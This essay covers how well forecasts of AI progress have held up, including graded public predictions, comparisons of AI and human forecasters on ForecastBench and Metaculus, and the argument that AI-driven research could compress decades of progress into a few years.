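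AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 confident public predictions. It had settled five by September, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal was correct. The four wrong predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so they don't fairly represent what AI researchers expected.

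A count of hits and misses also leaves out how late each event was. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic. AI experts' forecasts were better but still too slow, as were Todd's own from March 2025. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead happened in six to 18 months. An event that takes 18 months is only a year late, but it has taken three times as long as predicted.

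### Why the errors go in both directions

Todd's and Naam's conclusions can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A company can measure its system's score on a benchmark every day, find out which questions it fails, train it to do better, and spend more on computing power. Much of the work that Naam describes has no answer key, and a mistake that doesn't matter on a test may take a colleague hours to repair. Forecasters who used performance on one to predict the other would therefore underestimate progress on benchmarks or overestimate it at work.

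Wider change also depends on people outside the AI company. A hospital that buys a system for reading scans must still decide who is responsible for its mistakes and what its radiologists will do instead. Even if a forecaster correctly predicts the system's accuracy, hospitals may keep employing radiologists for decades afterward. Chemcor glass similarly went more than 40 years without a product that needed it.

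The choice of questions probably exaggerates the contrast. People build new benchmarks from problems that current systems cannot solve, so scores have plenty of room to rise. Bold predictions about society attract attention because they forecast great change soon, so the actual change can fall far short. It would be fairer to compare forecasts that the same people made on the same date about a test score and a related change at work. Benchmark scores also do not always rise faster than expected, as the 2021 forecasts of resistance to deliberate deception show.

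### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might eventually make better forecasts than the people in these contests. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger measured how well AI systems forecast using ForecastBench, a set of questions about real events. The best system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happened and zero if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave a 68% probability to the correct outcome on every question would score about the same.

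Superforecasters still scored better than AI models at that point. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. That would make Cowen's prediction about right.

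Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared the new systems with superforecasters' answers from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer. But the objection is fair, because questions change over time and the institute has to estimate how the 2024 superforecasters would have done on later ones.

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving human forecasters and AI systems the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But people took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the team of the best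 ten.

Success on these questions may not carry over to breakthroughs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI forecasters as still unproven on conditional questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted some policy. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on them. In the CUSP tests, older systems did no better than chance at predicting scientific advances.

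### If decades of progress fit into a few years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI capable of doing research could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. The amount of work AI systems can do is growing much faster than the number of human researchers, so total research effort could grow at that faster rate once AI can replace those researchers.

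The total might give little warning. Suppose, for example, that AI does 1% as much research as people do, its capacity triples every year, and the number of human researchers stays the same.

| Years from now | AI research as a share of human research | Total research effort compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01 times |
| 2 | 9% | 1.09 times |
| 4 | 81% | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 729% | 8.3 times |

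Total research effort would change by less than 10% in two years, which someone tracking only that total could easily mistake for noise. The AI share would grow ninefold in the same period, so it would be a much earlier sign, provided that someone could measure it and that AI could do the same kinds of work as the people it replaced.

If everything happened ten times as fast, the six and a half years from the discovery of fission to the first atomic bomb would shrink to about eight months. A parliament that meets once a year might not discuss the discovery before the bomb existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that governments should prepare for some of the resulting decisions, because future AI systems cannot always solve the problems in time. Preparations that are useful whenever a technology arrives, such as agreeing on who may authorise a new weapon, do not require an accurate forecast.

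The argument is weaker where progress depends on slow physical steps, such as running drug trials or building factories. Ten times the research effort will also produce less than ten times the progress if ideas become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues observed in many fields. A century of software advances within a few years is therefore more plausible than a century of medical advances.

Cunningham and co-authors replied in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining. Suppose better AI speeds up research by 10%, the faster research yields AI that adds another 5%, and the next round adds 2.5%. The gains shrink each round and total about 20%. In a self-sustaining loop, the second round might instead add 12% and the third 14.4%, and research would keep accelerating until something else limited it.

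Feedback from AI into AI research can still matter to a planner even if it fades. It would add to the growth that comes from larger computers and more researchers, and progress on benchmarks has already exceeded forecasts even though there is no clear evidence of a self-sustaining loop. The size of each successive gain gives better warning of such a loop than the date of the next milestone. To measure these gains, AI companies would have to report how much faster their research goes with AI than without it, using the same method for each generation of models.
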